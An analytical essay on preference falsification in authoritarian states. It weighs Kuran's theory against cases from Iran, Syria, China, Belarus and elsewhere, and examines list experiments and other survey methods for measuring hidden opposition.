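The Shah had survived an earlier revolt. After his government arrested Khomeini in 1963, the military quickly put down three days of violent protests, according to the BBC's *Two Weeks in January*. Troops fired on crowds again in September 1978, but this time the protests grew. Conscripts deserted over the winter. In February 1979 air force technicians mutinied, the generals declared the army neutral, and what remained of the Shah's government fell the same day.

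Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had ruled for 23 years and claimed about 90 percent of the vote in 2009. On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a street seller whom officials had humiliated, set himself on fire. Protests spread from his town to the capital. France's foreign minister offered Tunisia the expertise of the French police three days before Ben Ali fled on 14 January. Ben Ali's police had fired on demonstrators, but the army did not step in to save him. Tunisians still argue over whether the army's chief had refused an order to shoot. In Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, Kuran applied his theory to these events and warned that unforeseen uprisings could occur wherever repression kept people from speaking openly.

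On 25 January 2011, the first day of mass protest in Cairo, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called Egypt's government stable. Within days the police had lost control of the streets and the army had announced that it would not use force against the people. On 11 February the army took power from President Hosni Mubarak. In August 2013 the security forces, now under a military-backed government, attacked supporters of the elected president the army had just deposed. Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 people killed in one Cairo square in a single day.

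The Egyptian state was able to crush a large crowd, but in 2011 the generals had little reason to kill for Mubarak because they could drop the ageing president and keep their own power. Visible dissent gave them an occasion to replace him, and the military kept its hold on the country.

In Bangladesh, much of the opposition was already open. The main opposition party had boycotted the election of January 2024, and the government had jailed thousands of its members. In July students marched against a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. Police and supporters of the ruling party attacked them, and the United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died. The Supreme Court cut the quota sharply on 21 July, but by then the protesters were angry about the killings and soon demanded that the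 prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, resign. On the night of 4 August the army's commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Hasina fled to India the next day.

Nepal fits the theory of hidden opposition worst of all. It was a democracy with a lively press, and people complained freely about corruption. In September 2025 the government blocked most large social media platforms. Young people marched, and police killed 19 of them on the first day. The next day, crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister resigned. The army took control of the streets and negotiated with the protesters, who helped choose a former chief justice to lead an interim government. Protest can therefore spread very quickly even among people who were never hiding what they thought.

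### Acting "as if" in Syria

The best-known study of public pretence in an Arab dictatorship is *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), by the political scientist Lisa Wedeen. It examines the cult of Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000. Official speakers called him the country's "premier pharmacist". Wedeen found that few people believed such claims, even among those who made them. She argued that the regime wanted Syrians to act "as if" they revered Assad, and that its power lay partly in being able to make them say things everyone knew were absurd.

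Wedeen tells of an officer who ordered his soldiers to describe their dreams. One after another they reported visions of the leader's glory, but a soldier she calls M said he had dreamed that the officer's mother was a prostitute. His superiors beat and discharged him. Everyone present must have known that the other soldiers had not dreamed of the leader either.

In Kuran's theory, people who hide their opinions mislead one another, so a regime is in danger when they discover what others really think. But the Syrians Wedeen studied shared jokes and watched comedies that mocked official language, and they could already be fairly sure that their neighbours were pretending too. The cult kept them obedient by making each of them take part in it and reminding them that the state could punish anyone who refused.

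The fall of Bashar al-Assad, Hafez's son, on 8 December 2024 revealed little new about Syrian opinion, although at first sight it supports her argument. Syrians who had lived under his portraits tore them down within hours, but huge numbers of people had already marched against him in 2011. He had answered with a war that killed around half a million. Opposition had been visible for thirteen years, and he had survived it with the help of Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. In 2023 the Arab League readmitted his government, on the assumption that he had won.

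Bashar al-Assad fell to an armed offensive that reached Damascus in less than two weeks. Israel had badly weakened his ally Hezbollah, his Russian backers were fighting in Ukraine, and his soldiers earned too little to live on. Assad raised army pay by half as the rebels advanced, but his troops took off their uniforms and went home.

The fall was thus mainly a military collapse, and Wedeen's argument helps explain only part of it. Soldiers can also act as if they are loyal, and each one who leaves makes it more dangerous for the rest to stay, so a rout can spread much like a protest. But a hungry conscript who would not die for Assad was not necessarily a secret opponent, and might have fought on with better pay or Russian air support. Wedeen's argument better explains how the regime had kept people obedient without winning their belief, and so why it lasted.

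### Where the security forces held

In April 1989 Chinese students gathered in Tiananmen Square in Beijing to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader whom the party had pushed aside. By mid-May about a million people were on the city's streets. When the government declared martial law, crowds surrounded and stopped the army's trucks. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters.

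A model of civilian thresholds would not explain what happened next. The leadership arrested Xu, brought in units from other parts of the country, and waited. On the night of 3 June the soldiers shot their way into the city, killing hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

Slee uses Tiananmen to attack the assumption that there is safety in numbers. He argues that a government can ignore a small protest in calm times, but not one that grows big enough. Kuran assumes that joining the opposition becomes steadily more rewarding as it grows. But if a government tolerates protests by 1 percent of the population, shoots when 10 percent join, and loses control at 40 percent, a movement must pass through a stage where each new recruit puts the others in more danger. It can stop there even if nearly everyone wants the government gone. Some people will still join at that stage because, as Slee suggests,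 large protests matter more.

Alexander Lukashenko had ruled Belarus since 1994. In 2020 people queued for hours to sign nomination papers for his opponents and joked that his real support was 3 percent. After officials announced that he had won 80 percent of the vote in the August election, more than 100,000 people marched through Minsk on several Sundays. Workers at a state factory, supposedly his most loyal supporters, shouted at him to leave. Police detained nearly 7,000 people in the first few days and beat many of them severely.

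By then, protesters no longer had to guess whether others opposed Lukashenko. Some officers resigned, but the riot police and the army stayed with him. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced that he had a police force ready to help if things got out of hand. Officers therefore had good reason to think, correctly, that Lukashenko would stay in power and be able to reward or punish them.

Iran's regime has survived greater pressure. In January 2026 tens of thousands of Iranians protested against an economic collapse that they blamed on the government. The government cut off the internet and had its forces shoot at the protesters. Estimates of the number killed range from about 3,000 to 36,500. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked the country and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

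Many people expected Iran's regime to collapse. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reports that bettors on the prediction site Polymarket put the chance that it would fall by the end of 2027 at 55 percent on the day of the attack, and at 13 percent by early June. Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026) found that the opposition was still divided and government repression was growing.

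In October, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) drew on more than 75 interviews to describe the fiercest repression in decades. The authorities had detained thousands of people after the protests. State media kept showing confessions and announcing executions, and security officers threatened the families of Iranians who criticised the government from abroad. Many Iranians told Reuters that people tempted to protest were paralysed with fear.

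The journalist Vahid Pourostad gave the most direct explanation of the regime's survival in *Why Has the Islamic Republic Not Yet Fallen?* (2026), for Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster. He wrote that discontent had often exceeded the government's power to persuade, but never at the same time as a split in the leadership or a breakdown of the security forces. Supporters of the government had also held night-time rallies for weeks during the war. Some participants were surely sincere, and sincere or not, the crowds may have reassured the security forces.

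Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, distinguishes the regime's survival from whether it has become stronger or more legitimate. Zineb Riboua, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, goes further, telling Raufoglu in *The Islamic Republic Is Weaker Than It Wants The World To Believe* that growing repression reflects weakness. This may be true, but it is hard to test. If heavy and light repression can both be signs of weakness, neither helps predict a collapse. It is more certain that Iranians showed their opposition openly in January and that their rulers were still in power nine months later.

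Mass dissent was thus visible in Beijing, Minsk and Tehran, but the rulers stayed in power. Explaining the difference by the loyalty of the security forces can easily become circular, because a ruler whose soldiers have stopped obeying has almost fallen already. The explanation is informative only if something known beforehand affects what the soldiers do. Egypt's generals could expect to thrive without Mubarak, while the police in Belarus could expect to lose their jobs and perhaps go to prison if Lukashenko fell. These reasons are plausible but, as with civilians, much easier to see after the fact.

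### What happens if we study only collapses

A researcher who studies only fallen dictatorships will find hidden opposition in almost all of them and may wrongly conclude that it was enough to bring them down. Suppose that 80 of 100 dictatorships have widespread hidden opposition, and that five of those 80 suddenly fall. The researcher will find hidden opposition in all five but miss the 75 dictatorships that also had it and survived.

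The pattern would not even be good evidence that hidden opposition mattered. If hidden opposition made no difference and five of the 100 fell at random, there would be about a one in three chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that all five had it. The researcher has to look at the survivors too to tell whether dictatorships with hidden opposition fall more often than those without it.

It is much harder to find out what people privately think under a regime that survives, because they still have reason to lie. When a regime falls, archives open and people can describe what they used to believe. Slee argues that preference falsification can be diagnosed only after an uprising, since until then people who hide their opposition look the same as people who are content. He also asks why Kuran doesn't discuss the lack of successful uprisings in Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy. Germans might have been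 hiding their opposition or might have believed what they said, and a theory based on regimes that collapsed can't distinguish between the two.

Slee's claim is too strong, because East Germany's secret youth polls had recorded growing hostility before the marches began. But he is right that outsiders rarely have such data and, without it, can easily attribute their own opinions to a silent population.

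He also quotes Marquez, who doubts that "genuine" support, separate from money and fear, means anything. Marquez was discussing a 2011 newspaper report from Tripoli, where everyone had seemed to support the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi and then everyone was against him. But people's reasons for obeying matter, because someone who obeys only from fear may rebel when the police leave, while a sincere supporter will not.

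Comparing fallen regimes with China and Belarus reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. Those survivors are famous because huge crowds protested. Researchers rarely study dictatorships where a few people protested and nobody followed, or where nobody dared to start, even though those cases would show how often hidden opposition fails to spread at all.

### Can anyone predict a revolution?

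In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a debate on whether revolutions can be predicted. Kuran (1995) argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions would keep surprising people because people conceal their private preferences. The sociologist Randall Collins replied that prediction was possible with the right theory and accurate data, and cited his own forecast of the Soviet Union's decline as proof. Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist of revolution, doubted that revolutions followed a general pattern that could be used to forecast them.

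Kuran's claim is itself a prediction. It would be wrong if someone developed a method for regularly predicting revolutions without also predicting many that never happened. A single lucky forecast would not refute it, nor would a warning that some dictatorship will fall one day.

Collins wrote an essay around 1980 predicting a Soviet collapse and published it in a 1986 book, as Sanderson (1995) confirmed on a mailing list for sociologists. As the blogger Ian Welsh summarises the argument, the Soviet Union sat in the middle of its rivals, with more borders to defend than the West had, especially once China became hostile, and fewer resources to defend them. Collins concluded that the empire was overextended and would break up. His argument did not rely on what Soviet citizens privately thought.

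Other scholars disagreed about how much credit Collins deserved for predicting the Soviet collapse. Sanderson thought the prediction might have come true by luck and was not convinced by Collins's explanation. Hall, in *On collapse of USSR*, recalled Collins's view that world-systems theorists, a rival school, should have made the same prediction but were too fond of the left. A later Russian article, *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, treats the Soviet forecast as a real prediction but classes his later forecast about the future of capitalism as a warning.

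One correct forecast is not much evidence for a method unless we know how often the method has failed. Still, Collins and Kuran were largely predicting different things. Borders and resources change over decades, so they may show which empire is in trouble, but no one could have used them to predict when crowds would come out in Leipzig, which is the kind of event Kuran's theory is about. Kuran could be right that the moment of collapse is unpredictable even if Collins was right that the Soviet position was hopeless.

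Tilly's doubts about a single model of revolution are relevant to both Syria and Nepal. In an earlier book, he compared revolutions to traffic jams, which have many causes and shade into ordinary traffic, and contrasted them with eclipses, which follow a fixed schedule. On this view, it makes sense to study particular processes, such as the splitting of an army or the spread of a strike, without expecting them to combine in the same way each time. The two cases suggest he was right, since soldiers in Syria deserted as a rebel army advanced, while protesters in Nepal had hidden very little of their opposition.

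Some scholars think revolutions can be explained afterwards even if nobody can predict them. Nikki Keddie, a historian of Iran, compared them to hurricanes, which meteorologists can trace back to calmer weather but cannot forecast far ahead. The French sociologist François Chazel credits her with the idea that drastic events need not have equally large causes. He too thinks it is especially uncertain whether discontent will turn into protest.

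Kurzman rejects this compromise. He argues that explaining an event means claiming that people who had known its causes would have expected it. But Iranians in 1978 knew about the Shah's police, the mosques and the state of the economy, and were still confused about what would happen. He concludes that so much confusion may make any explanation impossible. His conclusion goes too far, because people in a crowd can be confused about facts that someone else could have discovered, such as how many of their neighbours were also considering joining the protests. Kuran's theory predicts this sort of confusion.

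The upheavals of 2011 and 2024 surprised most observers, but this does not favour preference falsification over its rivals. Kuran had said such events would be surprising, and Kurzman, Keddie and Tilly would all have expected the same. As with Lohmann's theory, the better test is whether private opinion was already hostile before the crowds formed, as Kuran expects, or turned hostile only afterwards, as Kurzman expects.

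## Surveys that try to measure hidden opposition

People who are asked directly whether they support a ruler still in power can't know who will eventually see their answers. Those answers are therefore public preferences, and may not reveal private opposition. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters*, the political scientist Rory Truex (2025) writes that he has never heard of a Chinese citizen getting into trouble over a survey answer, but that respondents may still feel unsafe. He also passes on a warning that some Chinese respondents treat a questionnaire like a school exam and look for the official answer, which they may do without being frightened of the government or opposed to it.

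To keep answers private, some researchers let respondents fill in a secret ballot during the interview, or play them the questions through headphones so that bystanders can't hear. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) points out that these methods hide an answer from the interviewer and the neighbours, but often not from an authority that later obtains the data. A list experiment gives more protection because it never collects an individual's answer to the sensitive question.

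### How a list experiment works

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe a survey they ran in Russia in January 2015 with about 1,600 people. Interviewers showed each person a list of politicians and asked how many the person supported, but not which ones. One randomly chosen group saw three names, all leaders of tame opposition parties. The other group saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin.

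People who saw three names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who saw the same three plus Putin's supported 1.92. The lists were assigned at random, so the two groups should have supported the first three politicians equally. The difference of 0.81 must then come from Putin, which means that 81 percent supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The five-point gap was small enough to be due to chance, and Frye and his co-authors concluded at the time that Putin's popularity was largely real.

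The method doesn't protect someone who supports none of the four people listed, because answering "none" tells the interviewer that he does not support Putin. Many Russians dislike all their politicians, so quite a few could be in this position, and a nervous one might say "one" instead. Frye and colleagues checked for this and found little sign that it affected their results much.

The greater drawback of list experiments is their imprecision. The 95 percent confidence interval for Putin's support was 85 to 88 percent with the direct question and 70 to 91 percent with the list. Blair and colleagues calculate that list experiments are typically about 14 times noisier than direct questions. The extra noise arises because only part of the sample sees the sensitive item and because people's opinions about the other items vary.

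List experiments encourage honest answers, but their estimates are noisier, so they can be less accurate than a direct question even when some people lie. In a survey of 1,000 people, lying has to distort the direct result by more than 5.6 points before a list experiment is likely to get closer to the truth, according to *Errata*, a later set of corrections to the article. The distortion has to be about 16 points for a survey of that size to detect lying reliably. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues examined, on subjects from vote buying to racism, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

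### Fidel Castro as a test of the method

List experiments also suffer from artificial deflation, meaning that their estimates tend to be too low even when nobody has anything to hide. People seem to undercount, especially on longer lists. Suppose Russians support an average of 1.2 politicians on a list of three, and 80 percent support a fourth, so the true average for the longer list is 2.0. If people overlook 10 percent of the names they support on the short list and 15 percent on the long one, they will report averages of 1.08 and 1.70. The difference implies that 62 percent support the fourth politician instead of 80, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that 18 percent of Russians were lying about their support.

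To check for this, Frye and colleagues ran placebo lists, which are list experiments about someone harmless. They chose Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, assuming that no Russian would be afraid to give an opinion of him. They later added the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a Communist. They also ran lists about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The security services had poisoned him in August 2020, and the state arrested him when he returned to Russia in January 2021.

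| Person | Date | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% (two lists) | 23 and 19 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
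| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The rows for Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin weaken what would otherwise look like strong evidence that a fifth of Russians were pretending to support Putin. The results suggest that Russians were equally afraid to admit disliking Brezhnev, which is implausible because he died in 1982.

For June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, subtracting Castro's 14-point gap from Putin's 21-point gap leaves 7 points that artificial deflation might not explain. But the published 95 percent intervals run from 12 to 30 points for Putin's gap and from 6 to 23 for Castro's. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be anywhere from −5 to 19, and we can't distinguish it from zero.

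Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's isn't a proper correction either, because deflation varies a lot from list to list. In the same survey, Frye and colleagues also tried lists of statements instead of politicians, such as "I usually read more than one newspaper or journal in a week". Putin's gap grew to 29 points and Castro's to 31, a difference of −2, with a margin of error of about 13. Both results are consistent with a hidden opposition of one Russian in ten or with no hidden opposition.

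Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the lists deflated everyone's support and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls said. Taking the gaps between Putin's direct and list figures at face value would mean believing that Russians had become much more nervous about Castro since 2015, and that they felt free to admit supporting Navalny just after his arrest. If the lists did deflate support, Navalny, Putin's best-known critic, must have been more popular than he looked, because deflation should have pulled his list figure below the direct one. If his list figure lost as many points as Grudinin's, about 35 percent of Russians supported him in March 2021, rather than 22.

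Nobody knows exactly what causes the deflation. One suggestion is that some people answer carelessly. A person who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, which implies 50 percent support for anybody. Random answers therefore pull every estimate toward 50 percent but can't carry it past 50. Carelessness could explain Putin's figures in 2015 and 2022, but not all of his drop in March 2021, from 63 percent to 40 and 44. It also couldn't explain Grudinin's figures, which moved away from 50, from 30 percent to 18.

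If deflation stayed about the same from year to year, the lists can still show changes in support. Between June 2021 and June 2022, support for Putin rose by 15 points on the direct question and by at least as much on the lists. Frye and colleagues take this as a sign that the invasion made him more popular.

However, a list experiment can't recover the opinions of people who refuse the interview. The cooperation rate in these surveys fell from 54 percent in June 2021 to 43 percent in June 2022. Of every 100 people approached in 2021, 54 took part and about 37 of them supported Putin. If 11 of his opponents had refused a year later and nothing else had changed, 37 of the remaining 43 would have been supporters, or 86 percent, which is close to the 84 percent that the pollsters found. This scenario is extreme, and there is some evidence against it. In November 2020, 45 percent cooperated,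 yet Putin's support was 63 percent. But refusals could account for part of the wartime rise, and neither a list nor a placebo would reveal this.

### How many Chinese support the Party?

Surveys that ask people in China directly usually find that about 90 percent support the Communist Party or its government. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, argue that this figure is far too high. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province.

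In June, 94 percent of respondents said that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91 percent that the government worked for the people, and 86 percent that China's system of government was the best they could think of. When Carter and colleagues put the same statements into lists, agreement fell to between 65 and 70 percent for Xi, about 65 percent for the government, and just over 50 percent for the system. The November results were similar. Carter and colleagues give the average gap as 28.5 points in one part of the article and 25.5 in another.

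Carter and colleagues do not mention using a placebo list. They corrected for people who agreed with every item or none, and got similar results after removing inattentive respondents, but neither step would show whether people were undercounting. In Russia, a gap of this size appeared for Castro. Carter and colleagues call their list figures an upper limit on the Party's support, since some people may be afraid to answer honestly even on a list. But if artificial deflation lowered those figures, true support could just as well be higher.

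Their comparison with Russia has the same problem. They write that Chinese respondents falsify their preferences almost three times as much as Russians do, but they used Russian results from 2015. In 2021 and 2022, the gaps for Putin were mostly about 20 points or more, close to the Chinese gaps, and Frye and colleagues attribute them mainly to the method.

This doesn't prove that the Chinese gaps are artificial too. The Russian interviews were face to face, and Frye and colleagues note that another team found the opposite error, artificial inflation, in a similar Russian list experiment online. If Chinese internet users behave like that team's respondents, Carter and colleagues have underestimated falsification. Only a placebo list in a Chinese survey could show whether their estimate is too high or too low.

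Carelessness can be ruled out as the main cause, although it would also move results toward 50 percent, as they did on the lists. High support for the regime fell, and low fear of protesting rose. But more than 60 percent of respondents would have had to answer at random to bring Xi's support down from 95 percent to 67. If 20 percent had done so, his support would have fallen by only nine points.

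Another result suggests that fear is not the whole explanation. When asked directly, 22 percent of respondents said they would be willing to protest or join a "collective walk" against the government. People too frightened to say they disliked Xi would probably not have told a survey company this, though some may have been thinking of small local protests, which are common in China.

The best evidence for real falsification comes from ethnic minorities. When asked directly, they seemed slightly more supportive than the Han majority. On the lists, their support for Xi was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. Undercounting alone would reverse the order only if minorities undercounted much more than the Han. Minorities also have good reason to be afraid, since the state represses them more harshly. But Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably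 detect a difference between groups only if it exceeds about 20 points, so this finding is at the limit of what the survey could detect.

In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2023) found smaller gaps. They surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in the spring of 2018 and asked how many groups they trusted from a list that included neighbours, the police and drug users. By this method, an estimated 77 percent trusted the central government, compared with 90 percent who said so directly, a gap of 14 points. For local government the gap was 5 points. The interval around the 77 percent estimate ran from 56 to 97 percent, which includes the direct figure, so even the 14-point gap could be due to chance.

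They found a larger gap on a more dangerous subject. China had abolished the term limit on its presidency that March, allowing Xi to stay in office indefinitely. Among people who gave an opinion when asked directly, 60 percent supported the change, but only 37 percent did on the list. It makes sense that people would be more guarded about a recent decision that benefited Xi personally than about trust in government generally. Artificial deflation can't easily explain why the gap was four times as large on one government question as on another, although the two questions used different lists and Nicholson and Huang don't mention a placebo either.

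Fear may not be the only reason people exaggerate their trust in government. Nicholson and Huang also measured how much people adjust their behaviour to impress others. Those who do so most exaggerated their trust in the central government more than others, but there was no clear difference in their answers about local government or the term limit. People may express trust in Beijing partly out of politeness. Social pressure is enough to make this preference falsification if they privately feel otherwise, but someone who was only being polite may be less likely to join a revolt.

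Results from earlier Chinese list experiments varied just as much. According to Nicholson and Huang, a nationally representative face-to-face survey in 2012–13 found a gap of only 4 points, while two online surveys found gaps of 25 and 28. Carter and colleagues object that the face-to-face survey used items that others could check, such as whether the person went to a sports match every week. They add that interviewers in such surveys have seen people count the items on their fingers, which can reveal which items they are counting.

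### An average of 14 points

Blair and colleagues combined 21 list experiments on support for authoritarian governments and their leaders. On average, support was 14 points higher when interviewers asked directly than in the list experiments, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 21. The gap varied widely, and Blair and colleagues expect half of all such gaps to fall between about 5 and 24 points, and 95 percent between −14 and 42. Nicholson and Huang's results and those of Carter and colleagues all fall well within the wider range, so we can't use the average to determine which of them is right about China.

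Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the gap measures hidden opinion only if the list itself doesn't distort people's answers. They report that 160 of 166 list experiments passed a standard test for such distortion. This is only moderately reassuring, because Frye and colleagues' other checks also turned up few problems, and they detected the deflation only by using placebo lists.

A second set of 13 studies asked about opposition to authoritarian governments. The share of people who admitted to it when asked directly was on average 8 points below the list figure. Deflation lowers the list figure, so it can't have produced this gap. If falsification and deflation were equally large in both sets of studies, falsification plus deflation would equal 14 points and falsification minus deflation would equal 8, which gives 11 points of falsification and 3 of deflation. The assumption is crude,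 and careless answering could also raise low figures and reduce high ones. Still, the two sets together are better evidence of hidden opposition than either alone.

Truex thinks that surveys almost certainly overstate support for the Chinese Communist Party, but that support is still broad. This seems fair, since even Carter and colleagues' lowest estimate has about half the population agreeing with the regime. Truex adds that no good, nationally representative survey has yet used a valid technique for sensitive questions. Online samples contain too many young, urban and educated people, and he has never seen a survey that properly represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. Yang and Lü did use two nationally representative Chinese surveys, one with a list experiment, to study what makes people trust the government. They found it hard to predict whether reluctance to answer honestly would make a given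 influence on trust look stronger or weaker than it was.

### What Shanghai said after a purge

A political shock can reveal falsification without a list if it changes what people feel they must say. On the evening of 25 September 2006, Chinese state television announced that the Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its chief in Shanghai, for corruption. Foreign media mostly described a power struggle between the country's new leaders and a Shanghai faction. Chen had been popular in the city. Interviewers for a national survey happened to be working there, and they questioned 119 people before the announcement and another 281 after it.

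Jiang and Yang (2015), in *Lying or Believing?*, compared the two groups on two kinds of question. Some were openly about loyalty, such as whether "following the government can never be wrong". Others were less obviously political and covered how happy people were, whether courts always sided with the government in major cases, and who had benefited most in the past decade. Jiang and Yang reasoned that people who believed the charges would be pleased and more likely to name officials as the main beneficiaries. People who saw a power struggle would be unhappier and more cynical about the courts.

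After the purge, expressed support in Shanghai rose by about 0.35 standard deviations compared with the rest of the country. The measure of actual support, built from the less political questions, fell by 0.5 to 0.6. People were less happy and more likely to think the courts did what the government wanted, but no more likely to say officials had gained most.

Jiang and Yang found evidence against another explanation for why the two measures moved apart, that some people sincerely became more loyal while others became unhappier. After the purge, but not before, people who scored unexpectedly low on actual support tended to score unexpectedly high on expressed support. Also only after the purge, respondents expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they might more easily have mistaken for state agents. Happiness had not fallen in Shanghai at the same time of year in 2005.

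The weak point is the measure of actual support. One loyalty question was whether people should respect the government's decision over a court's when the two conflict. Jiang and Yang count a yes as expressed support, and they count the belief that courts always agree with the government as a lack of actual support. But a person could consistently hold both views. A loyal citizen could also be unhappy to learn that the city's leader was corrupt. In a later online experiment, Jiang and Yang described a high official's dismissal to participants as either an anti-corruption case or a power struggle, and the answers mostly changed as they had predicted. That supports their reading of the questions, though it can't show what people in Shanghai were thinking in 2006.

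The increase in false support was greatest among the wealthy, the college-educated, frequent internet users and state employees. Jiang and Yang suggest that these people had the information to doubt the official story and a lot to lose by voicing their doubts. Private-sector employees also became less supportive, but did not pretend otherwise. This fits Kuran's account, in which people with the same opinion behave differently because they face different penalties.

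By the spring of 2007, stated trust in the central government had fallen in Shanghai relative to the rest of the country. Jiang and Yang think people in Shanghai felt freer to say what they thought, not that they had changed their minds about the purge. However, the comparison relied on two separate surveys, which asked noticeably different questions about trust in the Party.

If their interpretation is right, the amount of falsification can change within weeks, so a survey in a quiet year may be a poor guide to a crisis. But the Shanghai respondents were hiding doubts about the removal of a local Party boss whom many of them had liked, which is a much milder form of dissent than wanting the Party out of power.

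### Unanswered questions

Some people avoid a dangerous question by saying "don't know". Truex and his student Xiaoxiao Shen used such responses to compare self-censorship across countries. They took the share of people who did not answer questions about their government, democracy and human rights, and subtracted the share who did not answer harmless questions, such as how satisfied they were with their lives. The subtraction was meant to allow for people who had no opinions.

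The average difference was 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies, but scores were not reliably higher under more repressive governments. China scored among the highest, and Truex estimates that about 10 percent of Chinese people are uncomfortable giving their views of the regime in surveys. Most other authoritarian countries scored much like democracies. Shen and Truex took this as a reason to doubt that people under authoritarian rule widely feign support.

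Shamaileh's *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* (2024) shows why nonresponse rates can be a misleading measure of hidden opposition. In a hypothetical survey, replies range from 1 for strong criticism of the government to 5 for strong praise, with "don't know" at 3. If people know which reply the government wants, "don't know" already looks a little disloyal. Slight fear may lead a critic to say "don't know", but greater fear will lead the same critic to praise the government.

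In Shamaileh's model, a person chooses a reply between their real opinion and the government's preferred one. A simple form of this is

reply = (c × opinion + d × 5)/(c + d),

where c is how much the person dislikes lying and d is how severely the government punishes disagreement. Take a strong critic, whose opinion is 1, with c at 0.5. If d is 0.1, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to mild criticism. At 0.5 it gives exactly 3, or "don't know". At 0.9 it gives 3.6, which rounds to mild support. An index of unanswered questions would register this person only at the middle level of repression.

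Shamaileh then simulated 2,000 countries with the same private opinions and different levels of repression. As repression increased from a low level, the index rose and then fell. A democracy, a mild autocracy and a harsh one could all have the same score. In the harsh autocracy, nobody criticised the government, although 42 percent of the people were privately critical.

Real surveys contain similar cases. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3 percent of respondents said they lacked confidence in the government, and fewer than 2 percent did not answer. The index would count Uzbekistan as a country with little self-censorship. In Pakistan in 2001, many people did not answer, but more than half openly said they had little or no confidence in the government.

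Shamaileh's argument holds only if governments punish silence as well as criticism. Where they punish only open criticism, critics can safely answer "don't know" and the index could work, as Shamaileh accepts. But a low score can't show whether a government punishes silence, so the Uzbek figures are no evidence that people there were being honest.

The index may still help show who stays silent within one country. In China, women, older people, the less educated and people from rural areas left more questions unanswered. These groups are nearly the opposite of those who gave the most false support in Shanghai. Perhaps privileged people know the right answer and give it, while people on the margins keep quiet. Some of those who keep quiet may also just find political questions difficult, although the harmless questions should partly correct for that.

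### Sorting people by their answers

Jiang and Yang chose which questions to treat as sensitive. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, tried to infer this from the data instead. They used latent profile analysis, which groups respondents by similar patterns of answers. They expected to find sincere supporters, open critics and a third group, the likely falsifiers, who praised the government on some political questions and criticised it on others. The questions on which this third group gave praise would be the sensitive ones.

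Applied to the Shanghai survey, the method classed about 63 percent of respondents as supporters and 37 percent as critics before Chen's dismissal. Afterwards it classed 65 percent as supporters, only 6 percent as critics, and 29 percent as a new group whose answers conflicted. Many in this group agreed that it is always right to follow the government, but rejected the idea that courts should do so. It looks as if the number of critics hardly changed, but most of them began to hide their views.

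The evidence is less clear-cut than the result. Baik and Shen merged four groups into two for the period before the purge, and six into three for the period after. The later sample was also more than twice as large, which makes it easier to distinguish more groups. Part of the new group could therefore have existed before the purge.

Inconsistent answers also don't prove that someone is lying, since a person may sincerely trust the government and still want independent courts. The method correctly classified 96 percent of 1,000 simulated respondents, but Baik and Shen had programmed the falsifiers to reveal their real views on the less sensitive questions. Someone who lies on every question would look like a sincere supporter, so if the most frightened people are also the most consistent liars, the method will work worst in the most repressive countries. Baik and Shen warn against using it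 to label individuals, and recommend it for finding suspicious questions and roughly estimating how many people may be falsifying.

### What these surveys do not ask

Even a perfect survey of private opinion would show only whether opposition is hidden. Two of Kuran's imaginary societies had the same amount of private discontent, so a list experiment would give the same result in both, but one would collapse much more easily because its rewards and punishments were different.

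To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure people's thresholds, which none of these surveys tried to do. Carter and colleagues came closest. Of the 64 percent of respondents who said directly that they would not protest, 8 percent gave fear as the reason, which is about 5 percent of the whole sample. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent agreed that they would not protest because they were afraid of the consequences. If that figure is roughly right, many Chinese people might protest if it were safer, but we can't tell from it whether they would first need to see a thousand others in the street or a million.

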